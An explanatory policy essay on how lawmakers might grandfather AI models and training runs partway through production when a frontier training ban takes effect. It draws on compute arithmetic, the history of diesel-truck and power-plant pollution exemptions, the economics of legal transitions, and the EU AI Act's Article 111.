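# Grandfathering AI training runs when a frontier licensing ban takes effect

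## What a ban on frontier training catches midway

A frontier licensing ban forbids developers to train AI models above a set size or capability without a licence, which few or no private developers may get. Frontier models are the most capable of their day, and training is the long computation that produces them. A draft treaty and American bills of 2026 contain such rules. When a ban takes effect, developers will have models at every stage of production. Some will be planned, some partly trained, some finished but unreleased, and some in use by millions of people. Lawmakers must decide what happens to each. If they exempt what already existed, fully or for a time, they are grandfathering it, as lawmakers have done with old power plants when they tightened pollution rules.

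### From first run to release

A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest training run, developers use thousands of chips to process a vast body of text and adjust the weights step by step until the model predicts the text well. Most developers keep the details private, but Marin, an open project, trains in public. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and is trained on 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Open Athena announced the run on 2 September 2026 and expected pretraining to end 90 days later, on 1 December.

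A run's size is usually measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, or calculations, it takes. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish this from FLOPS, the number of operations per second, which measures chip speed. A common rule of thumb is that a run takes six operations per active parameter per token. Marin's run therefore comes to 6 × 23 billion × 18 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

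During a training run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from which training can resume after a fault. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training spreads many copies of a model across different chips and leaves numerous checkpoints. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a single consumer disk. So an order to stop a run halts the chips but leaves the partly trained model intact, and training can resume later or elsewhere.

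Developers then train the model further in a stage called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Post-training has become more important. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 with less training compute because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training. A lawyer who reads "end of training" as the end of the first run would leave out this stage.

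Developers then test the model and decide whether to release it, either as a service on their own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. After release, they usually go on training the same weights and put out the results under new version numbers. In a reply on the forum LessWrong to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov guesses that both OpenAI and Anthropic extend the original pretraining run in this way, so that some successive releases are checkpoints from the same run. That is an outsider's inference from published performance curves. If he is right, the same weights can be both a released model and a run in progress, and a law that sorts models into one category or the other will have trouble classifying them.

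### The threshold, and three ways a ban could come about

Most proposals set a compute threshold, a limit on the FLOP used to train a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues defend it as an indirect but practical stand-in for danger. Regulators can measure compute and act on it before a dangerous ability appears, whereas tests of a finished model may miss risks that nobody thought to test for. But better methods keep reducing the compute a given ability requires. Barnett cites estimates of that reduction from threefold to sixtyfold a year, and both papers accept that regulators would have to revise the threshold. This matters for grandfathering because each cut in the threshold has its own effective date and catches a new set of half-finished runs.

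The most familiar way to ban frontier training is a national licensing law, where a legislature forbids large training runs and an agency decides which exceptions to allow. Such a law can take effect quickly, but only within one country's jurisdiction.

A ban imposed by treaty takes longer to come into effect. In the regime Barnett considers, states prohibit training above the threshold, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. States usually sign a treaty some time before it enters into force, so developers would get a notice period even if no one intended it.

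The remaining route is a joint international project, in which several governments pool chips and researchers in one body and allow only that body to do frontier training. Other developers would wind down. Unlike a bare prohibition, such a project could take over a run in progress, along with its staff and checkpoints.

Enforcement may also limit what exemptions are possible. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss hardware that automatically shuts a cluster down once it passes a FLOP limit. Under that system, a legal exemption for a half-finished run would have no effect unless someone also changed the chips' settings.

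### Four groups of models on the effective date

Planned models exist only as chips, data, contracts and intentions, and they have the weakest claim to an exemption of the four groups. Nesov mentions a large first run that Anthropic has put off until January 2027, and guesses its size at 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Large sums are at stake even before such a run begins. According to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for computing capacity at SpaceX's two Colossus sites. But either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice, and the chips can still run existing models.

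Chip time already spent training a model can't be recovered. The same filing, from May 2026, describes Grok 5 as in training at Colossus 2. Its developer can argue that it broke no rule when it began and that a stop order would waste most of what it spent. But the runs under way on the effective date will probably include the largest yet attempted. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a rule that lets every run finish could allow models several times larger than any in use when lawmakers began their debate.

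Trained but unreleased models are the hardest for outsiders to see. Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had risen so sharply, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The developer of such a model has paid nearly the whole cost and may have earned little, and few customers would miss the model. A ban that covers only training would still let the developer use it internally, including for AI research. Deleting the model would not settle the matter between rival states either. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem because, once others know that a model exists, its developer may be unable to prove that every copy is gone.

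People use released models, and firms have built products on them. Under the regime Barnett describes, people could keep running existing systems, on the assumption that none is yet catastrophically dangerous. He notes that this would make restraint politically easier. If that assumption proved wrong, governments would have to monitor inference, the running of finished models, which is much harder to police than training because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. If the developer has published the weights, there may be no practical way to withdraw them.

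This last group is also growing fast. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it thought were smaller but could not rule out. In February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 became the first model known to pass 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI extrapolated that around 30 models would pass that mark by the start of 2027.

### What a drafter has to decide

An exemption needs at least five decisions.

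- The qualifying event is the stage that counts, such as start of training, end of training or release.
- The cutoff date is the date by which a model must have reached that stage. It can fall before or after the effective date. A backdated cutoff falls on or before the day lawmakers announce the rule, so that nobody can still act to qualify.
- The notice period runs from the announcement to the effective date.
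- The sunset period runs from the effective date to the end of the exemption. A drafter might give a half-finished run six months to end, or a released model two years on the market, or set no limit.
- The permitted changes are whatever a developer may still do to an exempt model, from small repairs to months of further training.

Each event that could qualify a run for grandfathering has a weakness. A developer can easily stage the start of training by launching a small run before the cutoff and enlarging it afterwards. The end of training is hard to date when post-training and later updates follow the first run. Release leaves a public record, but using it as the test gives developers a reason to release early and cut testing short. A drafter could instead require that a run had passed a stated number of FLOP by the cutoff, which is harder to stage but depends on trustworthy logs. Outside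 estimates would be too imprecise to replace those logs. When Epoch AI checked its method of inferring compute from test scores against models of known size, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

The rule on later changes to exempt models should be drafted as carefully as the dates. Epoch AI does not count new versions built on the same large training run as separate models. That convention is sensible for a database, but in a statute it would let a developer go on training an exempt model for years under its old name. Banning every change would prevent this but would also prevent security fixes. A workable rule probably has to cap the total compute that a developer may add after the cutoff, across all updates, so that a developer cannot avoid the cap by splitting a large update into small ones.

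Lawmakers also have to say which operations count toward the limit. Epoch AI's usual definition of training compute covers the final run but not the experiments before it. Chips also work faster on shorter numbers, and older chips do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. If the law doesn't say whether experiments count and how to count operations of different lengths, people could dispute whether a run exceeds the limit.

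### How much training fits into a notice period

A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second at an assumed 40% use. The assumption allows for the large share of time that chips spend waiting for data or for one another. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 7 hours, one of 10^25 about 3 days and one of 10^26 about 29 days. Ninety days' notice would leave time for three consecutive runs of 10^26 FLOP, all begun after the announcement.

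A cluster of that size was the largest in the world two years ago. In Epoch AI's data on record sites, Colossus 1 had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of comparison) in September 2024, and the record has since doubled every seven months. By November 2026 the largest known site was Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at 1.02 million and the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 818,000.

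The example's figure for speed per chip still holds. In August, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site, which then had 1.11 million H100-equivalents, at 2.2 × 10^21 8-bit operations a second. That is about 2 × 10^15 per H100-equivalent, or about 10^15 in the 16-bit format. At 40% use, the present site performs 6 × 10^20 operations a second, fifteen times as many as the cluster in the example.

No developer is likely to give a whole site of that size to one run. SpaceX, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies use much of their compute for experiments. The table therefore includes a run on a fifth of the site.

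| Training compute | 100,000 chips | A fifth of Colossus 2 (300,000) | All of Colossus 2 (1.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.9 days | 23 hours | 4.6 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 9.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | 48 days | 9.6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 96 days | 19 days |
| Total possible in 90 days | 3.1 × 10^26 | 9.3 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

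The row for 5 × 10^26 FLOP matches Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI lists as known. A developer could not have completed a run of that size within 90 days on the 2024 cluster, but it would take seven weeks on a fifth of Colossus 2. Many leading models need much less compute. According to backslashN, Anthropic disclosed late in 2026 that most of the Claude models it released this year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. Nesov interprets the wording to mean that Anthropic's largest models may have used more.

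Real runs last longer than these minimum times suggest, because developers have mostly used faster clusters to train larger models. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest data center at the time could do around 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days the original took. Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, since a developer would do better to start later with better chips and methods. A nine-month notice period would therefore cover any run that makes commercial sense, even one that began the day notice was given.

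Almost any notice period, however short, would be useful to a developer that is ready to train. Lawmakers would have to give less than two days' notice to keep every run at the largest site below 10^26 FLOP. But few developers could get ready after an announcement, because a company needs the data, the code and months of experiments to settle the training recipe before it commits its chips to a costly run. The developers best placed to use a 90-day notice period are those that already have a large run planned and the chips in place.

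## How pollution deadlines brought purchases forward and kept old plants running

In 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits that cut the permitted soot and nitrogen oxides from new diesel truck engines by 90% or more, starting with model year 2007. Truck buyers therefore had about six years' notice of a costly rule. The limits applied only to new engines, so anyone who bought a truck with an older engine could run it for as long as it lasted. Truck sales show how buyers behave before such a deadline, and the American power plants that Congress exempted from similar rules in the 1970s show what owners do with an exemption once they have it.

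### Truck sales before the deadline

The EPA expected the 2007 limits to add $3,230 to the price of a large truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts expected price rises of $7,000 to $10,000, on vehicles that could cost well over $100,000. Buying early avoided the increase. *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation* (Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, 2017) uses a model of the freight market to show a second, less obvious gain from buying early.

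In the model, a haulage firm buys a truck if the present value of its lifetime earnings, after running costs, at least covers its price. When a rule makes new trucks more expensive, firms buy fewer of them, and freight rates rise until a new truck pays for itself again. At a discount rate of 7%, a truck that lasts ten years must earn about $1,390 more a year to cover a $10,000 price rise. A truck with an old engine also earns the higher rate, although its owner never paid the higher price.

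Firms that foresee this buy extra trucks until the glut lowers freight rates enough to cancel the gain. The model therefore predicts a spike in sales before the deadline and an equal slump after it. Some fleets apparently bought too many trucks. In 2008 the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that Kevin Knight, head of the haulage firm Knight Transportation, called the early buying of 2006 a disaster because the spare capacity had cost fleets more than they saved.

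To test the prediction, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins used monthly US sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind, from 1991 to 2015. They estimated how sales normally varied with national output, the oil price, the season and the year, then compared actual sales with that estimate. Firms bought about 4,000 to 4,500 more trucks a month than expected in the seven months before the deadline, and about 4,700 to 5,200 fewer a month in the seven months after it. The early purchases came to some 30,000 trucks in total and raised monthly sales by around 30% of the average for the whole period, which was 14,367.

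The direction of that result is more reliable than its size. The estimate ranged from 2,200 to 7,400 extra trucks a month when the researchers tried windows of four to eight months, and a 66% rise in the oil price in 2007 made the rule's effect hard to isolate. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins also put the start of the rule in July 2007, but the trade press, including FleetOwner's *To pre-buy or not*, gave January 2007. If the trade press was right, six of the seven "early" months came after the deadline. *2007 Truck Market* (Smith and Lockridge, 2007) reports that dealers had stocked up on trucks with older engines, so buyers in those months may have been buying from that stock.

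The symmetry of the spike and slump is also weaker evidence than it looks. The regression gives each calendar year its own average, and in its simpler version this forces the unexplained sales within 2007 to add up to zero, so a high first half has to be followed by a low second half. The method may also miss much of the rush, because extra sales spread evenly over 2006 would be absorbed into that year's average.

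Other estimates are higher. Smith and Lockridge give the industry analysts' figure of about 55,000 trucks, and NADA, the dealers' association, cites a survey that found 104,077. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *New Analysis Shows Truck Manufacturers’ Scare Tactic*, points out that industry-funded studies find by far the largest effects. The consultancy ERM (2022) compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks and found no effect on manufacturing employment around four rounds of engine rules, including those of 2007. That doesn't rule out a rush in sales. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins had also rejected light vehicles as a comparison because oil prices and the economy affect the two markets differently.

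The EPA brought its 2004 diesel standards forward to October 2002. Lam and Bausell (2007), in *Strategic Behaviors Toward Environmental Regulation*, used US and Canadian figures for 1992 to 2003 and found that factories built 20% to 23% more heavy trucks in the six months before that deadline. They controlled for national output, fuel and truck prices, the season and a long-term trend, but did not measure the slump that followed. According to FleetOwner, fleets stocked up because they doubted the new engines' reliability, and sales collapsed afterwards. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins found no effect as strong as 2007's in 1998, 2002 or 2010. They suggest that 2007 stood out because its standards required the most expensive and least familiar technology.

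Buyers also act before rules are settled. In January 2026 the EPA had not settled the details of its 2027 engine standards, and the likely price rise had dropped from about $25,000 to about $8,000. Lockridge (2026), in *Will We See a Heavy-Duty Truck Pre-Buy in 2026?*, still found fleets buying ahead, including Foodliner, which had started three years earlier. Analysts doubted that the rush would be large, because fleets had too many trucks and were making too little money to buy more.

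### How power plants kept their exemption

When Congress tightened air pollution law in 1970 and 1977, it exempted existing power plants from the standards for new ones. Hsu (2006) explains that owners had invested under the old rules, and that pollution controls cost less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one. The exempt plants were supposed to close or modernise eventually, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, but many did neither. Around 2007, Potts reported that more than 60% of power plants were still wholly exempt from many of the Clean Air Act's requirements, and that only about a quarter had fully updated their pollution controls.

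The exemption gave owners a reason to keep old plants going. Suppose an old plant makes a unit of power for $45 and a new one could do it for $40. The owner will replace the old plant. If the law adds $10 per unit in pollution controls to the new plant alone, the owner will keep the old one. *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) argues that owners of exempt plants have an incentive to run them longer than they would with no regulation, and that permission to modernise without meeting the new standards strengthens that incentive.

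*The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006) notes that owners may also run old plants harder, which in theory could raise pollution in the short run. Huber (2011) calls the coal-plant exemption the most notorious example of over-generous relief. Revesz and Lienke call it the tragic flaw of the 1970 law, in a book that Oren (2016) reviews in *Struggling for Context*.

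Congress and the EPA limited the exemption. A plant lost it if the owner made a major modification that significantly increased emissions, but routine maintenance did not count. Whether a plant kept its exemption therefore depended on what was "routine" and what was an "increase", and with so much money at stake, owners and regulators fought over both words for decades.

One federal court held in 2003 that a repair was routine if it was routine in the industry. Under that reading, a plant could keep its exemption after a large repair if other owners commonly made the same kind of repair. Another dispute was over how to measure an increase in emissions, since a repair that lets a plant run for more hours can raise its yearly emissions without raising its hourly emissions. This question reached the Supreme Court in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy*, which *Bringing New Source Review Back*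 (Rabinowitsh, 2008) describes as settling how clean air law applied to old plants. The Court let the EPA use the yearly measure.

In November 2002, the EPA loosened several of the rules on plant changes and proposed a definition of routine maintenance, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The resulting rule would have used a threshold of 20% of the capital cost of replacement to decide whether a change was routine. A federal appeals court struck it down in 2006. Nash and Revesz accept that the looser policy allowed some worthwhile improvements that owners would otherwise have avoided, but argue that it also discouraged others they would otherwise have made.

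A strict test for keeping the exemption also has drawbacks. In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, Bushnell and Wolfram found some evidence that the risk of losing the exemption made owners spend less on their plants. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, shows that a spending limit would have this effect because some owners who would have spent slightly more stop exactly at the limit. A cap on the compute developers may add to exempt models would probably have the same effect, with many updates ending just below the cap.

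Congress set no end date for the exemption, and later attempts to add one failed. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan 2003) describes two failed Senate bills from October 1998 that would have held the old plants to the newer standards, one of them within ten years. Lawmakers can get a sunset period much more easily in the original law, when owners still want something from them, than decades later, when owners have an exemption to defend.

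### The argument over exemptions

Economists disagree over whether lawmakers should exempt existing investments from new laws at all. In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Kaplow argued that the risk of a new law is much like any other business risk, such as a rival inventing something better, which firms bear and plan for. If firms know that the government will shield them from new laws, they have less reason to avoid investments that a foreseeable law would make worthless. Disaster relief has the same drawback, since people who expect the state to cover flood losses are more willing to build on a flood plain.

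Kaplow later qualified this in *Transition Policy* (2003), saying that readers had sometimes missed his caveats and that he had sometimes written too exuberantly. But he still holds that new laws create gains as well as losses and that both need the same analysis, a point most discussions of grandfathering leave out. The case for compensating losses would then also support taxing gains. The owner of an exempt truck gains when the rule raises freight rates, and the owner of an exempt AI model would gain if a ban kept new competitors out.

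Shavell's argument for exemptions begins with a factory that fitted a smoke scrubber five years ago, as the law then required. A better and cheaper scrubber is now on sale, and a new factory should install it. The old factory would have to pay the full price of the new scrubber but would remove only a little more smoke than it does now, so it may be better to keep the old one. Shavell would exempt the old factory if switching costs more than the expected harm it would prevent.

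His example is an accident that would do $700,000 of harm. An existing safety device holds the risk at 7%, and a new one costing $20,000 would cut it to 5%. Switching would prevent only $14,000 of expected harm (2% of $700,000), so the owner should keep the old device. If the harm turns out to be $900,000, and a $22,000 device would cut the risk to 4%, switching would prevent $27,000 of expected harm and the law should require it. But if removing the old device and rebuilding around the new one adds $8,000, switching costs $30,000 and the exemption is worthwhile again. If the owner is already renovating, that extra work might cost only $1,000. Switching would then cost $23,000, and an exemption would no longer be justified.

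This is why Shavell accepts permanent exemptions for buildings but not for power plants. A house that stands 30 feet from a road when a new rule requires 50 will always be expensive to move, and the benefit of moving it stays small. Old power plants cost more to maintain each year while pollution controls improve, so the case for exempting a plant weakens as it ages. He also criticises the modification test for depending mainly on whether pollution rises, because a renovation that leaves pollution unchanged may still be the cheapest time to install better controls.

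Shavell and Kaplow disagree partly because they have different kinds of law in mind. Shavell agrees that firms need no exemption if they must pay for whatever harm they cause, because they will weigh the cost of switching against that harm themselves. But if the law sets a fixed standard, he argues, regulators can limit exemptions to cases where switching would be wasteful. He also argues that expecting an exemption won't distort what firms do today, because the current standard already dictates it. A factory, for example, can't choose a worse scrubber in the hope of being allowed to keep it.

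That last step fails for frontier training, because before a ban developers mostly decide when to begin a run and how large to make it. An expected exemption can therefore change their plans, as Kaplow feared. Truck buyers also controlled their timing, and many bought early. Shavell acknowledges in a footnote that exemptions can affect the parts of behaviour that regulation doesn't control.

Shavell's test also gives a half-finished run less support than its developer might hope. The test would ignore money already spent. It would compare the loss from a stop order, roughly the value of the finished model minus the remaining cost of finishing it, with the harm that the order prevents. The strongest argument for exempting the old factory was that its old scrubber still did some good, but a run that began under no safety standard has no such precaution. Shavell notes that in such cases only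 the extra cost of adapting something that already exists can justify an exemption.

Many people also defend exemptions on the ground that investors relied on the old rules. Shavell quotes a typical example from the US Supreme Court, which wrote in 1994 that "settled expectations should not be lightly disrupted". Kaplow considers this argument circular, because investors can count on a law staying the same only if lawmakers have promised not to change it, and everyone knows that laws change. A related worry is that unstable rules deter investment. Shavell replies that this may not be bad when the activity is harmful, since firms that meet a standard do not pay for the harm they still cause and so tend to engage in too much of the activity.

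Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness does not justify exemptions without meaningful limits. A limited exemption is easier to defend because it gives owners time to recover part of an investment they made lawfully and treats later entrants less harshly than a permanent one would.

The political argument for exemptions is probably the strongest in practice. In Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation*, the economist Robert Stavins explains that strict rules for new plants let legislators put most of the burden on factories not yet built. Existing firms welcome the barrier against competitors, and environmentalists get a strict standard, so a law may need an exemption to pass. Revesz and Westfahl Kong (2011) warn in *Regulatory Change and Optimal Transition Relief* that if generous exemptions keep newcomers out, the strict standard may apply to hardly anyone. They recommend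 setting the new rule and the exemption together, and suggest that a milder standard with a less generous exemption may achieve more.

### When a developer would rush

A simple condition shows how the terms of an exemption could affect a developer's decision to hurry. It is an illustration with invented numbers and comes from none of the studies above. A developer rushes if

p × q × G > c

where p is the chance that the ban comes, q the chance that the run will then qualify for the exemption, G the gain from holding an exempt model, and c the cost of hurrying. The developer pays c whether or not the ban comes.

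If p = 0.3, q = 0.8, G = $10 billion and c = $1 billion, the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.8 × $10 billion = $2.4 billion. This is more than c, so the developer rushes. Lawmakers could bring the expected gain below c in any of three ways. They could give shorter notice, so that q falls to 0.2. They could charge the owner of an exempt model 80% of its gain, which leaves $2 billion. Or they could backdate the cutoff, which makes q zero for any run that has yet to qualify. The last column of the table repeats each case assuming the ban is certain.

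| Rule | Expected gain if p = 0.3 | Rush? | Expected gain if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long notice, no charge | $2.4 billion | Yes | $8 billion |
| Shorter notice (q = 0.2) | $0.6 billion | No | $2 billion |
| Charge of 80% of G | $0.48 billion | No | $1.6 billion |
| Backdated cutoff (q = 0) | $0 | No | $0 |

While the ban is only a possibility, any of the three changes stops the rush. Once the ban is certain, the developer still gains more than $1 billion under either shorter notice or the charge, so it rushes. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to cut q below 0.1 or take more than 87.5% of the gain. A drafter who designs an exemption while the bill looks unlikely to pass could easily make both measures too weak.

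Only the backdated cutoff works at any value of p, and only after lawmakers announce it. Before that, developers can guess that some cutoff is coming and start early to try to beat it. With the original numbers, a 12.5% chance of a ban is enough to make the rush worthwhile. Governments have backdated cutoffs in other fields, and developers who know this may start even sooner.

For trucks, Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins instead recommend phasing standards in or rewarding early compliance, so that no single date brings a sudden jump in cost. That would lower G in the condition above. This approach suits a ban less well, though lowering a compute threshold in steps would have a similar effect.

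The condition leaves out harm to other people. If a developer saves time by cutting safety tests, c may hardly rise, even though the public bears more risk. The condition also treats each developer in isolation. A company that expects its rivals to win exemptions has more to lose by missing the cutoff, which raises G.

### Where trucks and power plants are poor guides

Pollution rules are based on the assumption that new equipment is cleaner than old, so owners who keep old plants running defeat the rules' purpose. A frontier ban is based on the concern that the next model may be the dangerous one, so if people go on using exempt models for many years, that is roughly the intended result. Owners who rebuilt old plants under the name of maintenance are a closer parallel, because a developer could likewise turn an exempt model into something close to a new one. This would also be harder to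 detect than a plant repair, which involves contractors, invoices and a shutdown, because a developer can retrain a model on its own chips without anyone outside noticing. Some AI laws, including the EU AI Act, therefore need their own tests of when a changed model counts as new.

The truck rush mostly moved purchases from one year to another. A firm that missed the deadline could still buy a truck with a cleaner engine for a few thousand dollars more. A developer that missed the cutoff for a frontier ban might be unable to train a comparable model at all, so it would have far more reason to hurry. Each run that beat the cutoff would also add a model that the ban would otherwise have prevented, rather than replace a later and safer one.

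The harm from early truck purchases was also gradual. Each extra truck added a little pollution, and in the model by Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins, the glut offsets part of that pollution by driving some of the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road. If frontier models carry the risks that would justify a ban, one extra training run could do more harm than all the others combined.

Model weights don't wear out, whereas trucks and power plants eventually do, even if their owners can delay it for decades. A model's commercial life normally ends when better models arrive, and a ban would hold those back. An exemption without a sunset period could therefore last even longer than the one for power plants.

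Finally, the truck figures are averages over many fleets, but very few companies can train a frontier model. Even a good estimate of how truck buyers respond to a deadline is little help in predicting what three or four particular developers would do. Lawmakers would learn more from those companies' training plans and chip contracts, if they could get them without revealing the deadline.

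## The EU AI Act's extra time for models already on the market

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Article 111 covers systems and models already on the market when each stage began. It is probably the closest thing to a grandfathering rule for frontier models in any major law now in force. But the Act does not ban training or require a licence for it, whatever the model's size, and for frontier models Article 111 only delays duties of disclosure and safety.

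Those duties fall on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, usually counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. Its developer must also test the model for dangers and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

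The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### Two years for models released before the cutoff

Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*. For models placed there later, developers must comply from the day of release.

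The qualifying event is therefore release in the EU, and the cutoff date is the same as the effective date. The notice period was a year, which was long enough for a developer to begin almost any sensible training run after the Act entered into force and still release the model before the cutoff. The sunset period is two years.

The extra time gives developers two years without these duties but only one year of protection from fines. Suppose a developer released one model on 1 August 2025 and an identical one on 3 August. The duties apply to the first model only from August 2027, but to the second from its release. *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that fines for breaking the rules on these models apply only from 2 August 2026. Until then, the developer could not be fined under these rules for either model.

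### What counts as release

A developer places a model on the EU market by making it available there for the first time, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. The General FAQ also counts a model that a company uses internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Some models that the public never saw may therefore have qualified, though probably not those that a developer kept purely for its own research.

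A training run in progress on 2 August 2025 got no extra time, however much the developer had already spent on it. A finished model also got none if it was still waiting for its safety tests or was on sale only in the United States. Clifford Chance explains that if a customer builds a US-only model into an app and sells the app in the EU, the Commission treats the model as on the EU market from then on. The original developer is normally responsible for the model, unless the developer has clearly ruled out its use in the EU.

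The extra time depended on when a model was released, so the Commission did not have to inspect training logs. This rule also gave developers a reason to release early, but a fairly weak one, since doing so only delayed paperwork and safety duties.

### Developers with unfinished models

The Commission published guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the cutoff. They cover developers that, on 2 August, had trained, were training or were planning to train a model with systemic risk for later release in the EU. Clifford Chance reports that the Commission expected these developers to notify it within two weeks of 2 August. The Commission also invited any developer about to release a model to contact the AI Office immediately about how it would comply. For a company partway through a training run, that meant raising any difficulties before an inspector found them.

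The first year was also lenient in practice. The Commission had helped produce a voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show they comply. Until 2 August 2026, if a company had signed the code but did not carry out all of it immediately, the AI Office would treat the company as acting in good faith and work with it. The law did not exempt unfinished models, but their developers had a year to adjust if they cooperated.

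Older models received a further concession. A developer may have trained a model on material that a proper copyright policy would exclude, or may have kept poor records of its sources. The only thorough remedy is to retrain the model without the material. Unlearning, which adjusts a finished model so that it loses what it learned from particular data, costs less but is less reliable. According to Mayer Brown (2025), another law firm, the guidelines do not require retraining or unlearning for models released before the cutoff if it is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving the data would be a disproportionate burden. Clifford Chance adds that a developer must state and justify any gaps it leaves in its public summary for these reasons.

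This concession follows the same logic as Shavell's exemption for the old factory. It also shows that an exemption can depend heavily on record-keeping. Oddly, this one rewards developers with poor records, because they have a better excuse than those with good records.

The Act's duty to notify could be more useful to the drafter of a ban than the extra time. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Governments that wanted to exempt runs in progress would need a register of such notifications before the cutoff, or developers could later claim to have started runs they had only planned. But a fifth of the Colossus 2 site could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about a day, so a developer that decides on such a run at short notice could finish it well before the notification is due.

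### When an updated model is still the same model

The value of the extra time depends on how the Act treats updates to a released model. Article 111(3) doesn't mention updates, but the guidelines partly address them. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run and includes everything the original developer does to the model afterwards, including fine-tuning and other post-training. If the developer carries out a new large pretraining run, the result is a new model.

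Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the modified version if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or risks. As a rough guide, the Commission assumes this when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company then has to document only its own changes and any new training data.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and released it in the EU in May 2025. One third of that compute is 10^25 FLOP. The table shows the consequences of further training in November 2025, three months after the cutoff.

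| Further training in November 2025 | Compute added | Result under the guidelines | When duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developer adds reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Same model | By 2 August 2027 |
| Original developer does a new large pretraining run | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | New model | On release |
| Another company adds reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | That company becomes responsible for the modified version | On release, for the modification |
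| Another company adds reinforcement learning | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Too small to make that company responsible | No new duties |

The first and third rows describe the same training, yet their dates differ by almost two years. The Commission had considered treating them alike. Clifford Chance reports that earlier working documents applied the one-third test to the original developer too, so a large enough update would have produced a separate model. The Commission dropped this from the final guidelines.

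The distinction makes some sense for deciding who must write the documentation. The original developer has to keep its documents up to date throughout the model's life, so they will eventually cover its own later training, but not an outside company's. However, the distinction is a poor measure of how dangerous a model has become, because the lifecycle rule lets the original developer do any amount of post-training.

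Law firms differ in how confidently they interpret the rule. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, concludes that later development by the original developer never creates a new model. Clifford Chance is more cautious: it thinks the guidelines strengthen the argument that an updated model keeps its extra time, but advises companies to weigh all the available guidance. This caution seems justified because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

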